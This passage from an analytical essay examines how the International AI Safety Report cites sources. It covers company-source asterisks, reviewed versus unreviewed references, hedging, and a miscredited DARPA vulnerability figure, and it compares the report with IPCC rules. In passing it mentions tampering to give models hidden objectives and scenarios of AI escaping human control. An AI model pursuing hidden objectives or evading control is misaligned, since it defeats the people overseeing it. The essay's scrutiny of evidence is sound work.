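The notes also never define an AI company. The writers evidently include large technology firms, since an Apple preprint on mathematical reasoning has an asterisk. They also include the management consultancy McKinsey. The asterisk on its 2025 survey of how businesses use AI is at least arguable, because the survey came from a division called QuantumBlack, AI by McKinsey. But the 2026 list also puts one on a 2020 McKinsey report about semiconductor manufacturing. A survey of public trust in AI by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, another firm that sells advice on AI, has no asterisk. Reuters and *The New York Times* have none either, which is sensible, because neither makes its money from AI.

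A source funded by a company gets no asterisk unless the company also published it or employed enough of its authors. For example, OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create most of the FrontierMath mathematics problems and has access to many of them. The 2026 list cites Epoch AI's page about FrontierMath without an asterisk, which is correct under the note because Epoch AI is not a for-profit AI company. Readers would have to find out elsewhere whether OpenAI had an interest in the test.

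The asterisk is still useful despite these cases. The first 290 entries in the 2026 list have 92 asterisks, most of them on documents such as system cards, product announcements and technical reports from well-known developers, where the label is clearly correct. Only a handful are doubtful, though checking every author's affiliation would probably find more, since these are just the ones that stand out. The 2025 disclaimer that the classification may not be exhaustive would account for a missing asterisk, but not for one on a paper from Princeton.

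### How many sources have one

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the report's sources by type, so the counts here come from parts of the reference lists. Each entry falls into one of four groups, based on the version the writers cited. A paper from a journal or conference counts as reviewed. Any entry with an asterisk goes in the second group, whether it is a preprint or a company document. The third group is unmarked preprints, and the fourth is other unmarked sources, such as institute reports, blog posts, datasets and news stories.

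The longest stretch of references is nos. 140 to 226 in the 2026 report, which support its account of what current models can do and how they may improve. Another is nos. 49 to 116 in the second Key Update, on safeguards and on models that anyone can download. The third is just the first nine references on fake content and crime, nos. 282 to 290 in the 2026 report. It is included because the other two don't come from a chapter on risks.

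| References | Journal or conference | Asterisk | Unmarked preprint | Other unmarked source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 report, nos. 140–226 | 26 | 27 | 17 | 17 | 87 |
| Second Key Update, nos. 49–116 | 9 | 20 | 28 | 11 | 68 |
| 2026 report, nos. 282–290 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

In the capabilities stretch, 30% of the entries are from journals and conferences, 31% have an asterisk, and the two unmarked groups make up about 20% each. Of the 27 entries with an asterisk, 18 are preprints and nine are documents or web pages that companies published themselves, only one of which is a system card. Another 17 preprints have no asterisk, so about half of the stretch's 35 preprints are marked.

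Epoch AI, some of whose staff served on the writing team, produced 11 of the 17 other unmarked sources, or an eighth of all sources in this stretch. METR produced two more. The remaining four are Stanford University's annual AI Index, a survey of forecasters, a report from the research organisation Forethought and a Reuters story about Meta's spending. Most of the grey literature in this part of the report therefore comes from one institute, which would be hard to guess from the reference list because its only special mark is for companies.

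The count of 26 slightly understates how much of the research has passed review, because at least four other entries also exist in a reviewed version. Two are R1 and Chinchilla. The third is a paper on whether developers will run out of training text, which the 2026 list includes both as a preprint (no. 206) and as a conference paper (no. 267). The fourth is GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, which a conference on language models accepted in 2024. Counting these four as reviewed would raise the reviewed share from 30% to 34%.

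The figure of 27 undercounts research by companies, because the reviewed column also contains some. At least four of the 26 papers there came mainly from companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Scale AI). Adding them would raise the companies' share from 31% to 36%, and checking every affiliation might raise it further. Subtracting the doubtful marks would lower it slightly.

The stretch from the second Key Update has far fewer reviewed sources, 13% of the total, and far more unmarked preprints, partly because Bengio was writing about very recent research, much of it from the same year. Nine of its 20 asterisks are on developers' announcements of models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. These announcements are mainly evidence that the models exist, so the asterisks are less worrying than their number suggests. A few entries could have gone in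 another column. For example, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI is on arXiv, but it counts here as an institute report because Bengio cites it as one.

None of the nine references on fake content and crime is a preprint or has an asterisk. Six are from journals or conferences, including a student-edited law journal, which does not use the usual kind of peer review. The other three are an FBI warning, a Europol report and a report from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Nine entries are too few for meaningful percentages, but researchers in law, psychology and business had been studying deepfakes for years before the 2026 report, so it is not surprising that the writers found journal articles to cite.

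None of these stretches is a random sample, and the mix of sources varies a lot by subject. In the 2026 report, 31 of the first 39 references, which mostly give examples of AI models and products, have an asterisk, but none of the nine on crime do. Counting only one of these groups would give a misleading picture of how much the report relies on company documents. Of the first 290 entries, 32% have an asterisk, close to the 31% in the capabilities stretch. In the interim report, 30 of the first 84 references (36%) have one, but that list also opens with model announcements. Only a count of a whole list would give a reliable overall figure, and the 2025 list has more than 1,360 entries.

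In both stretches of the reference list, a source without an asterisk is more likely than not to be one that the writers cited in an unreviewed form. Sixty of the 87 entries in the capabilities stretch have no asterisk, and 34 of those sixty (57%) are not from a journal or conference. In the stretch from the second Key Update, 39 of the 48 entries without an asterisk (81%) are not from a journal or conference. The finding doesn't depend much on the exact percentages. Readers can usually tell whether a source was cited in a reviewed form from its entry, which names the journal, the conference or arXiv, but they have to turn to the back of the report, because the number in the text looks the same for an article in *Nature* and a blog post from METR.

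## How the text signals that evidence is weak

Readers learn little about a source from its reference number, so they depend on the surrounding sentence to judge how strong the evidence is. In the Introduction to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that "the evidence base for these risks is uneven". They give cybersecurity vulnerabilities and harms from AI-generated media as examples of risks with "robust empirical evidence".

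The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report describes many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but only limited data on how common or severe they are. It also says it is unclear whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. The "robust" evidence therefore shows that these harms happen, but a government deciding how much to spend on them also needs to know how often they happen.

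### Attribution, hedges and disagreement

The simplest signal is to say who made the claim. In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Readers can tell that the figure comes from a company, but only the reference list names Anthropic.

The International AI Safety Report is less careful in its section on biological weapons. It describes "a recently published real-world uplift study", meaning one that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In that study, AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. The source is Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 4, so a developer was reporting on its own product, but only the asterisk shows this. The report does warn that earlier studies, which found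 little or no effect, had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and it later adds that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results.

The most common hedges are verbs such as "suggest" and "indicate" and adverbs such as "likely". The writers use them most systematically in a table of four kinds of cyber threat. They report "confirmed use" of AI in real operations for phishing (including deepfakes) and influence operations, but only "indications" that AI can help with data theft and the development of attacks. They judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, but that its role in the other two threats is probably secondary to other factors.

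The table is better than a bare list of hedges because it includes reasons and quotations, but some of the quotations are weaker than their label. Under "confirmed use" for phishing, the writers quote Microsoft's remark that "this escalation may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI", which is a guess about a cause. Other quotations in the same cell are firmer. Of the 14 sources in the table, 11 have an asterisk, and several of those come from firms that sell protection against cyberattacks, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The three without an asterisk are from the World Economic Forum, the US Director of National Intelligence and the European Union's diplomatic service.

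Where experts disagree, the report usually sets out both views. The interim report said that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2026 report says that some experts find loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention. It also explains that they disagree about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. However, "some" and "others" could describe an even split or 95 experts against five.

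Wording such as "some have argued" can also make a small literature look larger. In a box on tampering, which means interfering with a model's development to change its behaviour, the writers contrast people who expect hidden objectives to be hard to detect with "other researchers" who expect security measures to suffice. They cite only two sources for this disagreement. One is from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and is cited for both sides. The other is a Forethought report, and two of its three authors, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, are on the 2026 writing team. Citing one's own work is acceptable, but a reader would not guess from this wording that the people cited include the report's own writers.

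### Evidence gaps

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the 2025 report that the contributors had restructured it since the interim report, partly to highlight evidence gaps. In the 2026 report, the writers discuss these gaps under a separate heading in each section on a risk. The gaps are of several kinds:

- **Manipulation.** Researchers don't know whether AI is as good at persuading people of false things as of true ones. Ethical objections make realistic experiments difficult.
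- **Cyberattacks.** Most evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally risky. Researchers have looked less at chemical risks than at biological ones.
- **Reliability.** Nobody has a standard way to test how dependable AI agents are, and there is little evidence on how groups of agents fail when they work together.

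When the evidence is weak, the risk may be larger or smaller than the report suggests. A model may score too high on a cybersecurity test because the questions were in its training data, or too low because the testers failed to draw out everything it could do. Bengio and colleagues mention outsiders who reportedly drew more capability out of some models than pre-release testing had. They also say it is unclear whether evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk from biological weapons.

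Developers withhold certain results on biological weapons because publishing them could help an attacker, so some of the evidence missing from the report may exist where its writers cannot see or cite it.

The lists have had some effect on how others present the report. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) gave much of its coverage to uncertainty and missing evidence. It quoted the writers' admission that these gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim", and also quoted a gap in the evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. But the lists describe whole fields of research, so they seldom show whether a particular citation is weak, and they may be several pages away from the claim it supports.

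### No defined scale

None of the three editions defines a scale of confidence or likelihood in its introductory pages or lists a section on one in its table of contents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, attaches numerical ranges to words like "likely". Without such ranges, one reader may take "very likely" in the table of cyber threats to mean 75% and another 99%, and neither can be shown to be wrong.

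The word "plausible" is looser still. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and the sentence doesn't rank them. The report also contains useful forecasts and scenarios prepared with outside organisations, but a forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't rate the evidence for a claim about the present.

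A single scale would also combine judgments that are better kept separate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. The diagram is designed for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but it could also work for an assessment. Agreement gets a high rating only when the assessors have different incentives, so that their biases don't all favor the same conclusion. Four AI companies reporting the same thing would not get a high rating for agreement, however confident each of them was.

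### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, and researchers need time to learn how the changes affect society. The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may introduce measures that don't work or that do harm, and such measures can be hard to remove. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

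The International AI Safety Report presents this as a problem for policymakers, but it also supports the report's use of unreviewed sources. A minister who has to decide this year will have to use whatever evidence is available. If the report left out everything that had not passed peer review, the minister would know less than the specialists do, and might take the omission as a sign that there was little to worry about. A flawed preprint is usually better than no evidence, as long as the minister knows about the flaws.

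The argument is sound but limited, because urgency changes how much evidence someone needs before acting, not how much evidence there is. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%, so a weak study that raises a reasonable estimate from 3% to 8% is enough to justify it. If the possible loss were £100 million, a chance of 1% would be enough, and the minister should have acted before the study came out. But the estimate after reading the study is 8% in both cases, because a larger possible loss doesn't make a weak study more likely to be right.

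The distinction matters when precautions are expensive. If the precaution in the first example cost £5 million, it would be worth buying only if the chance were above 25%. A minister who understood the study would reject the precaution. One who read a confident sentence without the caveats might put the chance at 50% and spend £5 million to avoid an expected loss of £1.6 million. This is the dilemma's risk of acting too early, and overstated evidence increases it. The writers therefore most need clear hedges where they have the strongest reasons to cite weak sources.

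Peer review takes time, which is a reason to cite a preprint from last month, but not one from five years ago that nobody has confirmed.

Bengio handled weak evidence well in his late note about OpenAI's o3 model in the 2025 report, giving readers the news early while showing how little followed from it. He used the company's test scores as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, but wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks from the model.

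### Two claims from summary to source

Two statements about cyberattacks in the 2026 executive summary have no reference numbers, so a reader has to find the section on cyberattacks to learn where they came from. Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software", and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations".

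In that section, the competition claim has two references, neither of which is peer-reviewed or has an asterisk. One is DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), a press release from the US defence research agency that ran the contest. The other is a preprint by the winning team about its own system. The claim about attackers rests mainly on reports by AI companies, all of which have asterisks.

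| Place in the 2026 report | The competition | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | One AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Criminal and state-associated groups are actively using AI |
| List of key developments | No mention | AI companies' analyses "indicate" such use |
| Key points of the section | One agent found 77% and came in the top 5% of over 400 teams | "Strong evidence" of use, but an uncertain effect on scale and severity |
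| Main text of the section | One system, in a contest that allowed conventional tools, found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities | AI developers' analyses "indicate" use by groups associated with nation-states |

The 77% is wrong in every version because it was the combined result of all the competitors' systems, not one system's. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. DARPA first gave the total planted as 70, which makes the share 77%, but later corrected it to 63, which makes it 86%. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the finalists' systems, also attributes the 77% to all seven finalists "collectively". Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported finding 28 vulnerabilities, which would be only 44% of the corrected total even if all 28 were planted. The writers may have read the press release alongside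 the winning team's preprint and credited the winner with the combined result.

The ranking in the key points can't come from this contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that 42 teams competed for seven places in the final, and the finalists' systems then ran without human help. There were not 400 teams, and the systems did not compete against humans. The figure probably comes from a separate contest, AI vs. Humans, which had about 400 teams and in which AI teams reached the top 5%. The writers cite a preprint about that contest elsewhere in the section. Someone appears to have merged the two results while shortening the text.

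The summary also leaves out that the organisers planted the vulnerabilities. The software was real, but the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training. Some were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, tried fuzzing, an ordinary automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Under laboratory conditions and without a language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers credit mostly to language models. The researchers' preprint is dated four days after the 2026 report came out, so the report's writers could not have used it.

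AI systems can clearly find software vulnerabilities, and the better evidence for this may be the 18 flaws that the competitors found and nobody had planted. But a reader of the summary would believe that one AI agent can find about three quarters of the flaws in ordinary software, which the contest did not test.

The claim about attackers is better supported. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published some. Outsiders can't check the companies' logs or how they decided that an account belonged to a particular government's hackers, but it's unlikely that several competing firms all made up the same thing.

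The wording gets stronger between the main text and the executive summary. In the main text, company analyses "indicate" that groups associated with nation-states use AI. The key points refer to "strong evidence" about "state-sponsored" attackers, and sponsorship is a stronger claim than association. The executive summary presents this use of AI as fact, without mentioning the companies, although the list of key developments a page earlier credits them in a sentence that is not much longer.

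The summary also omits the caveat that matters most for policy, that nobody knows whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall. It does say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI, but that is about the future. A minister could easily take "actively using" to mean that AI caused the recent rise in attacks, though the report's table suggests that other factors probably matter more for ransomware and data theft.

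### Reviewing the report and reviewing its sources

Bengio and colleagues write that more than 100 independent experts guided the 2026 report. In the Introduction, they describe all of these experts as part of the writing team, but elsewhere they put that team at just over 30 people. The experts checked the draft, which is a different job from peer-reviewing the studies it cites, but readers may conclude that they checked the evidence too.

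Reviewing the draft report does not further test the studies it cites. A journal reviewer receives a full account of a study's methods and can ask for more data, another analysis or a weaker conclusion, and the editor can reject the paper if the authors refuse. A reviewer of the draft report sees one or two sentences about the study and a reference number. They can say that the sentence is unfair, that the study is poor or that the writers have missed a better one, and the writers can then change the sentence or remove the citation. But the reviewer can't make Anthropic run its uplift study again with more participants, and Anthropic doesn't have to answer any questions about it.

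Reviewers cannot be expected to open every source, since the section on cyberattacks alone introduces 86 new references. They missed the mistake about the competition, although the cited press release is short, public and written in plain English. DARPA had already credited the finds to all the competitors' systems together, so peer review of the release would not have prevented the mistake, and someone needed to compare the report's sentence with the release.

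Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the draft, and its section on cyberattacks relies heavily on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other parts of Google. These companies are well placed to notice when the writers have misread a report, but they can't independently review their own findings.

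## Cut-off dates and sources that change after they are cited

Reviewers can compare a draft only with the evidence that exists when they read it. Work on the 2025 report stopped on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out about nine weeks after that cut-off. In both cases, new results appeared before publication, and some sources already in the reference list kept changing.

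A late cut-off lets the report cite recent work, most of which has not been peer-reviewed. NeurIPS took submissions in May 2025 and announced its decisions in September. The International Conference on Learning Representations announced its next decisions in January 2026, after the cut-off. A paper accepted by either conference before the cut-off could therefore hardly have covered GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, or Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November and which the report lists among its examples of AI systems. By contrast, the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates a result for GPT-5 to the week of the model's release.

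*Remote Labor Index* and *UpBench*, two preprints from the last weeks before the cut-off, test AI agents on work that people are paid to do remotely. The report's writers cite them only as examples of such tests, and an unreviewed preprint is good enough for that. A cut-off six months earlier would have given conferences time to decide on more of the cited preprints, but the report would then have described AI as it was before GPT-5.

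### The note on o3

OpenAI announced its first results for o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the writers had stopped work on the report. Bengio left the chapters as they were and put the results in a two-page "Chair's note" before the key findings, so readers can tell that the rest of the report predates o3. He wrote part of the note in the first person, saying that until recently he had thought one of the results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

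The chart places o3 at its announcement date because OpenAI had not released it. Bengio cautioned in the caption that o3 and some other recent models had benefited from extra computing power during the tests and from better supporting software. He left the report's risk assessments as they were and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since they were written. However, the note lists the chart's sources by author and year, without the usual reference numbers, so the asterisk is missing from OpenAI's own announcements there.

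When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the product did worse on some of the same tests. Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath, where OpenAI had announced more than 25%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch AI used a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI misreported its result. The December scores came from a model that the public never got to use, and a reader who ignored Bengio's caveats would have expected too much of the product.

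### What the Key Updates changed

A two-page note can cover one development but not a year's worth. The UK government published the two Key Updates to cover the main changes between full editions.

The two updates also gave the series a more regular way to include late evidence. Eighteen people wrote the first update and 13 wrote the second. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both, and both have numbered references with asterisks. This is a smaller version of the process for a full edition, whereas the o3 results had appeared under the Chair's name.

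By October 2025, outsiders had also had time to examine the tests themselves, and the first update included context that Bengio had no room for in January. For instance, it reported higher scores on a version of SWE-bench, one of the tests in the chart on o3, but also cited an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the test problems, against 18% for similar tasks from other tests. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. The update also cited a study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human solutions.

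The updates are selective, however. The second update covers risk management but not society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which it leaves to the 2026 report. The stated purpose of both updates is to report new developments, not to correct the January edition. Neither covers the weeks between a full edition's cut-off and its publication. The second update came out on 25 November 2025, just before the cut-off for the 2026 report, and that report's contents page lists no Chair's note.

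### Half an hour of programming

The 2026 report gives different values for one of its first figures, which comes from a source that keeps changing. In the list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents "reliably" manage "some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. That sentence has no reference number. The section on current capabilities gives 25 minutes and the section on 2030 gives 30 minutes, both for a success rate of 80%, and their references lead to METR.

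The method comes from the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

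The reference list credits the paper to METR and names no journal or conference, so the writers cited it as an institute's report. The entry has no asterisk because METR is a non-profit. It doesn't show whether any version of the paper has passed peer review. It also gives an older title, without the word "Software", and a change of title made the reviewed version of the Chinchilla paper easy to miss. The other source, cited for the 25 minutes, is a METR blog post from July 2025.

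The paper's abstract has changed as well. METR first released the paper in March 2025, but the abstract now gives a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI did not release until April. arXiv keeps older versions, but the link in the reference list opens the newest one, so readers may not see the version the report's writers read.

Bengio and colleagues seem to have taken the latest numbers from METR but cited older documents that explain the method. They pair the 25 minutes with a 50% horizon of "just over two hours", which fits METR's figure of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR added that result in August 2025, after publishing the blog post.

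How reliable is "reliably"? METR uses a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 137 minutes and the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, β is about 0.8. On the same curve, a 90% success rate would require tasks of about nine minutes, and 95% would require tasks of less than four. These are rough extrapolations, since METR says that measuring very high success rates would take many more short tasks. But a programmer who failed one half-hour task in five would not usually be called reliable, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the report that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings.

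"Some tasks" is better wording. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the task, so a programmer who already knew the code might need much less than half an hour.

### METR revises its numbers

On 29 January 2026, five days before the report came out, METR (2026) announced a new version of its test. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and changes were for tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The 50% horizons moved by quite different amounts:

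| Model | Old test (minutes) | New test (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These changes, though large, were smaller than the margins of error. The old range for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the new estimate. METR's announcement doesn't list 80% horizons, so it doesn't give the effect on the half-hour figure. If GPT-5's curve had kept the same steepness, its 80% horizon would have risen in proportion, from 25 minutes to about 39.

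The January revision matters more for the report's projections. Bengio and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and that at this rate the systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The revision left METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 at 196 days, though METR had not retested the models from before 2023. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

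If the 80% horizon was half an hour at the cut-off and grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, a doubling time of 196 days would bring it to about seven hours by the end of 2027. A doubling time of 131 days would bring it to about 28 hours, or more than three working days, so the report's milestone for 2030 would arrive about two years early. METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the test, so the faster rate may be partly due to the new tasks.

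On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, a penalty that had made every curve slightly too flat. The mistake had made the strongest models' 50% horizons too high, and METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had generally made 80% horizons too low, so the correction should lengthen GPT-5's half-hour 80% horizon, if it changes it at all. The text of METR's explanation does not give the corrected figure.

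METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. Some alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizons for most of these models. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and it can often double or halve a horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the time a person needs for a task is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes. The report's figure is at the edge of that range. "About half an hour" was a fair summary of METR's results at the cut-off, but the true figure could have been 15 minutes or an hour.

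New models made the figure out of date faster than either revision did. In November 2025, before the cut-off, METR posted a 50% horizon of nearly three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 19 December, it added Claude Opus 4.5, at almost five hours. The report came out more than six weeks later and still put the most capable systems at just over two hours. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was a little over an hour in the corrected results, more than twice the report's half hour. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours.

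The writers could have warned readers that the programming figures were already out of date by adding a paragraph on Claude Opus 4.5 at the front of the report, like the note on o3, even if they couldn't be expected to keep up with every development.

### Corrections and withdrawals

A finding can also become less useful without being wrong. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) announced changes to its studies of how AI affects developers' speed, partly because many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. The 2025 result may still be right for the people and tools in that study, but it is less informative about how programmers work now.

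METR makes such changes fairly easy to follow. Its results page has a dated log that includes the March mistake, and it has published the data for both versions of the test. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section for corrections. The 2025 report has an email address for enquiries at the front, with a request to send questions about the content to the Scientific Lead as well. The 2026 report has only the general address. Neither notice covers how to report an error, who would decide whether to correct it or how people who had already downloaded the report would find out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had to admit an error about Himalayan glaciers, has a written procedure for this.

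The report also needs a procedure for handling its own mistakes, such as crediting a single AI agent with finding 77% of the vulnerabilities in the DARPA competition. A reader who noticed that mistake could write to the general address but would not know how the message would be handled.

A withdrawn source would be harder to deal with than a revised one. When authors withdraw a preprint, arXiv keeps its page and adds a notice. Readers who follow the link will learn of the withdrawal, but most will see only the sentence in the report. The writers could drop the claim from the next edition, but by then ministers and officials might have been repeating it for a year.

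## How other scientific assessments treat unreviewed sources

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the International AI Safety Report, so the IPCC's rules are the obvious comparison. The IPCC adopted its procedures for writing reports in 1999 and tightened them after it published a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, is a newer comparison.

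### What the IPCC allows

The IPCC's members are governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports on climate change. Under an annex to the procedures of the IPCC (2013), authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work "if available". They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations, since these can contain crucial information.

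Under the annex, newspapers and magazines are also "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, which leaves room for exceptions. Blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media and privately communicated scientific results are unacceptable, with no such qualification.

Each IPCC chapter's authors must review the quality and validity of every source before they use it. The annex has nothing like the AI report's six-point list, so the authors have to decide what quality means, but it is clearer about who is responsible. The coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter, must ensure that their team follows the annex. Review editors, who cannot oversee chapters they helped to write, guide the team in applying it consistently. The IPCC has also briefed authors on unreviewed sources at their meetings.

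IPCC authors who want to cite something the public cannot obtain must send a copy to their working group's support staff. The group's co-chairs give it to any reviewer who asks, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody alleges an error. Under a separate rule on contributions to the first draft, the IPCC should archive a hard copy of anything that exists only in electronic form. A hard copy would work well for a web page that its publisher keeps editing.

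Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see whether a reviewer objected to a source and how the authors answered. The AI reports contain no such record.

### The glacier error

In its 2007 report, the IPCC's second working group wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The group cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which reported a forecast by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. Large glaciers in the Himalayas are hundreds of metres thick and would take far longer than a few decades to melt.

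The next sentence in the IPCC report gave glacier areas for 2035 that seem to come from a 1996 report published by UNESCO. The 1996 report gave those areas for 2350, and for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. Somebody apparently miswrote 2350 as 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas.

The IPCC's procedures at the time already included an annex whose title referred to "non-published/non-peer-reviewed sources". The authors had a duty to assess the WWF report and evidently did not do it well. During review, the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, but the date stayed in. In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

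The IPCC accurately reported the date WWF had given, but WWF was wrong. Comparing the IPCC's sentence with its source would therefore not have revealed the error, although the same check would have caught the AI report's mistake about the 77%. Somebody needed to ask where WWF had got the date.

The asterisk would not have helped with the glaciers. It marks company sources, and WWF is a charity.

### The 2010 review

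The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures (InterAcademy Council, 2010). Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the review committee.

The committee did not recommend banning grey literature. At the press conference, Shapiro said that technical reports, conference proceedings, observational data and model results were often appropriate for IPCC reports, according to Scientific American. The InterAcademy Council blamed the problems on guidelines that were too vague and authors who did not follow them. It recommended more specific guidance, a list of unacceptable types of literature, and strict enforcement so that readers could see which sources were unpublished or not peer-reviewed.

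A ban on unreviewed sources would have removed much of the IPCC's evidence on how to reduce emissions. In a 2011 study, Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk of the University of Gothenburg examined about 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on effects and adaptation, and 36% in the volume on reducing emissions. Anyone writing about energy prices or government programmes needs figures from ministries and international agencies, which do not usually publish in journals.

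The last figure is close to the 30% for the stretch of references on AI capabilities in the 2026 report. The two figures are counted somewhat differently, because the 30% includes conference papers and the 2001 report's other references include books that may have had some review. Still, a low share of journal articles is not unique to AI. The two reports differ in who wrote their other sources. Many of those in the 2026 stretch came from AI companies or from a single institute, Epoch AI.

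The IPCC accepted the committee's recommendation to flag unreviewed sources in October 2010 and revised its procedures the following May. The new annex lists unacceptable sources but does not require authors to flag unreviewed ones. It instructs them to put all sources in the reference section, where readers can judge each source by its publisher's name.

*New Scientist*, which had printed the 2035 date, criticised the IPCC's rules on unreviewed sources in June 2012. The IPCC's secretariat replied with a statement clarifying the rules, according to IISD (2012), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The lack of a flag on unreviewed sources is a real loss for readers, though probably a smaller one than it would be in AI. Most readers of a climate report can guess that a WWF publication was not reviewed by a journal. The publisher's name is less helpful for an arXiv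 preprint, because a conference may have since reviewed and accepted it.

### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors must also express uncertainty in a common vocabulary, choosing terms mainly by how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. The IPCC's 2010 guidance has two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood.

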